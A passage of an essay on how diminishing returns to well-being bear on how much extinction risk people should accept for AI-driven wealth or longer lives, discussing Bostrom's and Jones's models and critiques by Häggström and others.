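The human case might offer a similar solution. A total utilitarian doesn't care whether well-being belongs to a former human or to a newly designed mind. If enlarged humans turned resources into well-being as efficiently as any super-beneficiary, giving them all the resources would be as good as B on the total view. But this would not help super-beneficiaries who already existed and wanted resources for themselves.

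Concern for relative position is a different problem because more wealth doesn't solve it. Suppose that half of a person's well-being depends on what they can buy, with a ceiling they can easily reach, and the other half is proportional to humanity's share of all wealth. C would then give them about half the well-being that A would, however large T became. If people compared themselves only with other humans, C wouldn't make them worse off in this respect, because their ranking would stay the same. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival has. If the rival also wants to have more, no division of the universe can satisfy them both.

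## How much risk a richer future would justify

People who can get nearly everything they want from a small share of resources have little reason to take risks for a larger one. Suppose that a person's present life is worth 1, that the best life they could reach is worth V, and that a gamble leads either to that life or to death, which is worth 0. If the chance of death is p, the gamble is worth (1 − p)V on average. It beats the present life as long as p is below

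1 − 1/V

If V is 1.1, the person gains by accepting a risk of up to about 9%. The limit rises to 50% if V is 2, and to 99.9999% if V is a million. The upper part of the well-being curve therefore matters to choices people make long before anyone is rich enough to reach it.

### Speed and safety

In 2003, Bostrom drew different conclusions about risk from the total view and from person-affecting views. On the total view, whether a civilisation ever settles the stars matters far more than when. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the lives that could exist, while extinction loses all of them. He calculated that cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so a total utilitarian should choose safety over speed when the two conflict.

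On a person-affecting view, settling the stars in 10 million years would do nothing for anyone alive today. If nobody now alive had a real chance of using the resources of space, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each existing life. Bostrom thought that loss would be a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. But technological forecasts have a poor record, so he thought it overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that some people alive today will benefit. A 1% chance of living a billion years is worth 10 million years on average, if each year is as good as the last.

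With diminishing returns, the same chance could be worth very little. Suppose each doubling of a person's remaining years adds the same amount of well-being. Going from 40 years to a billion takes about 25 doublings, so a 1% chance of a billion years is worth a quarter of one doubling, or about seven guaranteed extra years.

If the benefit is astronomical, existing people will see it only if humanity survives and they live long enough. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population each year. For the sake of existing people, cutting an already small extinction risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of little more than a year.

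### Risking extinction for higher consumption

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for the wealth that advanced AI might bring. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, but each year of use also carries a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. He calls the risk figures "completely made up". For simplicity, the model applies all the growth and risk at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

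Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If AI adds a fraction g to consumption each year and the yearly risk is δ, people should go on using it until

v = g/δ

Here g/δ is 10. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra money does them less good. When γ is 1, v rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10 and people should stop using the AI. That takes 40 years of AI growth and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. When γ is 3, people should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5. Since v is already 6, people should not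 use the AI at all, even when γ is 1.

Jones's second model has a single risk, which people face when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for different benefits.

| Benefit of AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
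| 10% growth, life expectancy of 200 years | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, life expectancy of 200 years | 95% | 30% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies little risk. In this model, a year of life is worth 6 points today and could never be worth more than 7, so an immediate jump to 7 would justify a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting for time, which lowers the maximum justified risk to one in fourteen.

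At γ = 1.25, within the range from the happiness surveys, Jones's formula gives limits of 17% for fast growth and 32% for infinite consumption. These are several times the limits at γ = 2, so someone who accepts the survey estimates can't use his more cautious results.

Longer life changes the result because a lower death rate offsets the risk of extinction directly, regardless of how much well-being extra consumption adds. Jones gives a simple example in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of every life then doubles total well-being, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. This assumes that the added years are as good as the original ones.

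Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the limit. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, lower discounting cuts the limit at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If AI also doubles life expectancy, lower discounting raises the limit from 30% to 91%. Much of that increase comes from Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever.

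Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. After a 2025 correction to the code, pausing turned out to be the best choice in some cases.

### Risking extinction for a longer life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when existing people should want AI that far surpasses human abilities to arrive. The benefit at stake is a long, healthy human life. He sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as digital minds with moral status, and does not rely on mind uploading, so the argument does not need the 2003 premise about cosmic wealth.

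Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it immediately had a probability p of killing everyone, it would still raise life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If survivors gained only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

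The 97% figure depends on valuing distant years as much as near ones. If people value each year 3% less than the one before simply because it is further away, 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as 40, and the limit falls to 44%.

Bostrom also accounts for diminishing value, using the same kind of formula as Jones but applying γ to years of life instead of consumption. He takes γ = 0.26 from health economics. In the simple choice between 40 and 1,400 years, this lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%. But the same γ implies that people should accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining years, which most people would surely refuse. For someone who would accept at most a 10% risk for the same gain, the formula gives a limit of 42% for 1,400 years.

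A steeper view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that life beyond about seventy adds little. He accepts that this would justify much longer delays, but he thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

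Most of the paper is about how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Without discounting, existing people would live longest on average if the launch came after eight months. If the risk started at 50%, the best wait would be 9.4 years. A fuller version uses 3% discounting and assumes life after the launch is twice as good. Adding diminishing value to that version lengthens the best wait from zero to 1.1 years when the risk starts at 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years when it starts at 50%.

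An even larger benefit would barely change these waiting times. With safety improving by a tenth each year and no discounting, launching immediately is best if the risk is below 18.6%. If life after the launch were infinitely good, that threshold would rise only to 19.2%. Once the benefit is large, the best time to launch depends almost entirely on whether waiting removes risk faster than people die. Whether well-being has a ceiling therefore matters much more for deciding whether to launch at all than for deciding when.

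However, the model's death rate is too high for short waits. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. But most of those deaths are decades away, and only about 0.8% of people die each year now. With that rate, the same formula gives a wait of nearly eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

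Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they can build superintelligence and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years while they test the actual system. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### Objections to the gamble

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also doubts that the models reflect what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

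This is a guess rather than a survey result. But if he is right and people care only about their own lives, they must think a thousand-year life is less than about 1% better than the one they expect. It seems more likely that people also care about what happens to everyone else.

In the online discussion, Jan Kulveit similarly argued that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that calculations of their own healthy years leave this out. Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

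Bostrom replied that he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct. He thought its implications were worth working out because it might be one part of a more plausible mixed view. He also argued that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed. That argument answers the point about families better than the point about humanity's survival, which he left for a separate analysis. Häggström thinks that disclaimers like Bostrom's about the person-affecting view let him disown the recommendations when challenged, while policymakers may still act on them.

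Someone else in the discussion pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable, and that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. Jones acknowledges that his own model also treats a chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of people. Many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that this could justify accepting less risk.

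Other critics asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Medicine might slow ageing without it, and people might be able to wait for it through cryonics, which preserves them after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify delaying superintelligence longer. But he said that longevity research has been slow, that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, and that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could strike in the meantime. His paper models a sudden fall in the death rate before launch but doesn't estimate how likely one is, so it can't show how much weight these alternatives deserve.

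A failed gamble could also be worse than death, for example if AI allowed a few people to dominate everyone else forever. If losing could be as bad as winning would be good, no prize would justify a more than 50% chance of losing.

### Tiny chances of huge gains

If well-being rises in proportion to resources without limit, very small chances of very large gains can outweigh everything else. Suppose a person can choose between 1,400 more years of life for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁸ years, the amount their share of the Virgo Supercluster could support. If they gamble and lose, they die at once. The gamble gives 10²⁶ years on average, so someone who maximises expected years should take it, even though they would almost certainly die. Philosophers call this willingness to stake everything on a tiny chance "fanaticism".

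The same problem affects public decisions. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. In 2016, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this claim literally. Only a limit on total moral value could remove the problem. A ceiling on each person's well-being would not, because the claim relies on the enormous number of future people.

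Jones finds that when γ is 1 or less, the prospect of infinite consumption justifies any risk of extinction short of certainty. He calls this "unappealing" and notes that economists usually focus on values above 1. But an unappealing conclusion about gambles is weak evidence about how much good resources can do, because someone could accept that a vast fortune would be enormously good for them and still reject the rule that people should always maximise expected well-being.

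Real resources are also finite, which matters a lot if well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption. On Jones's scale, a person with 10²⁸ times today's consumption would have about 70 points a year instead of 6. That gain would justify a 91% risk of death, which many people would still find reckless. But a one-in-a-trillion chance of the same consumption would be worth almost nothing.

A ceiling on well-being rules out fanatical gambles for one's own benefit. If no life can be more than ten times as good as the 1,400-year life, nobody should give that life up for a less than 10% chance of a better one. But a ceiling can also make people extremely cautious. Someone who already has 99.9999% of the most well-being they could ever have should refuse a two-in-a-million risk of death, which is about the risk of a long drive, even for a trillion times their present resources. That refusal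 makes sense only if the extra resources would do them almost no good.
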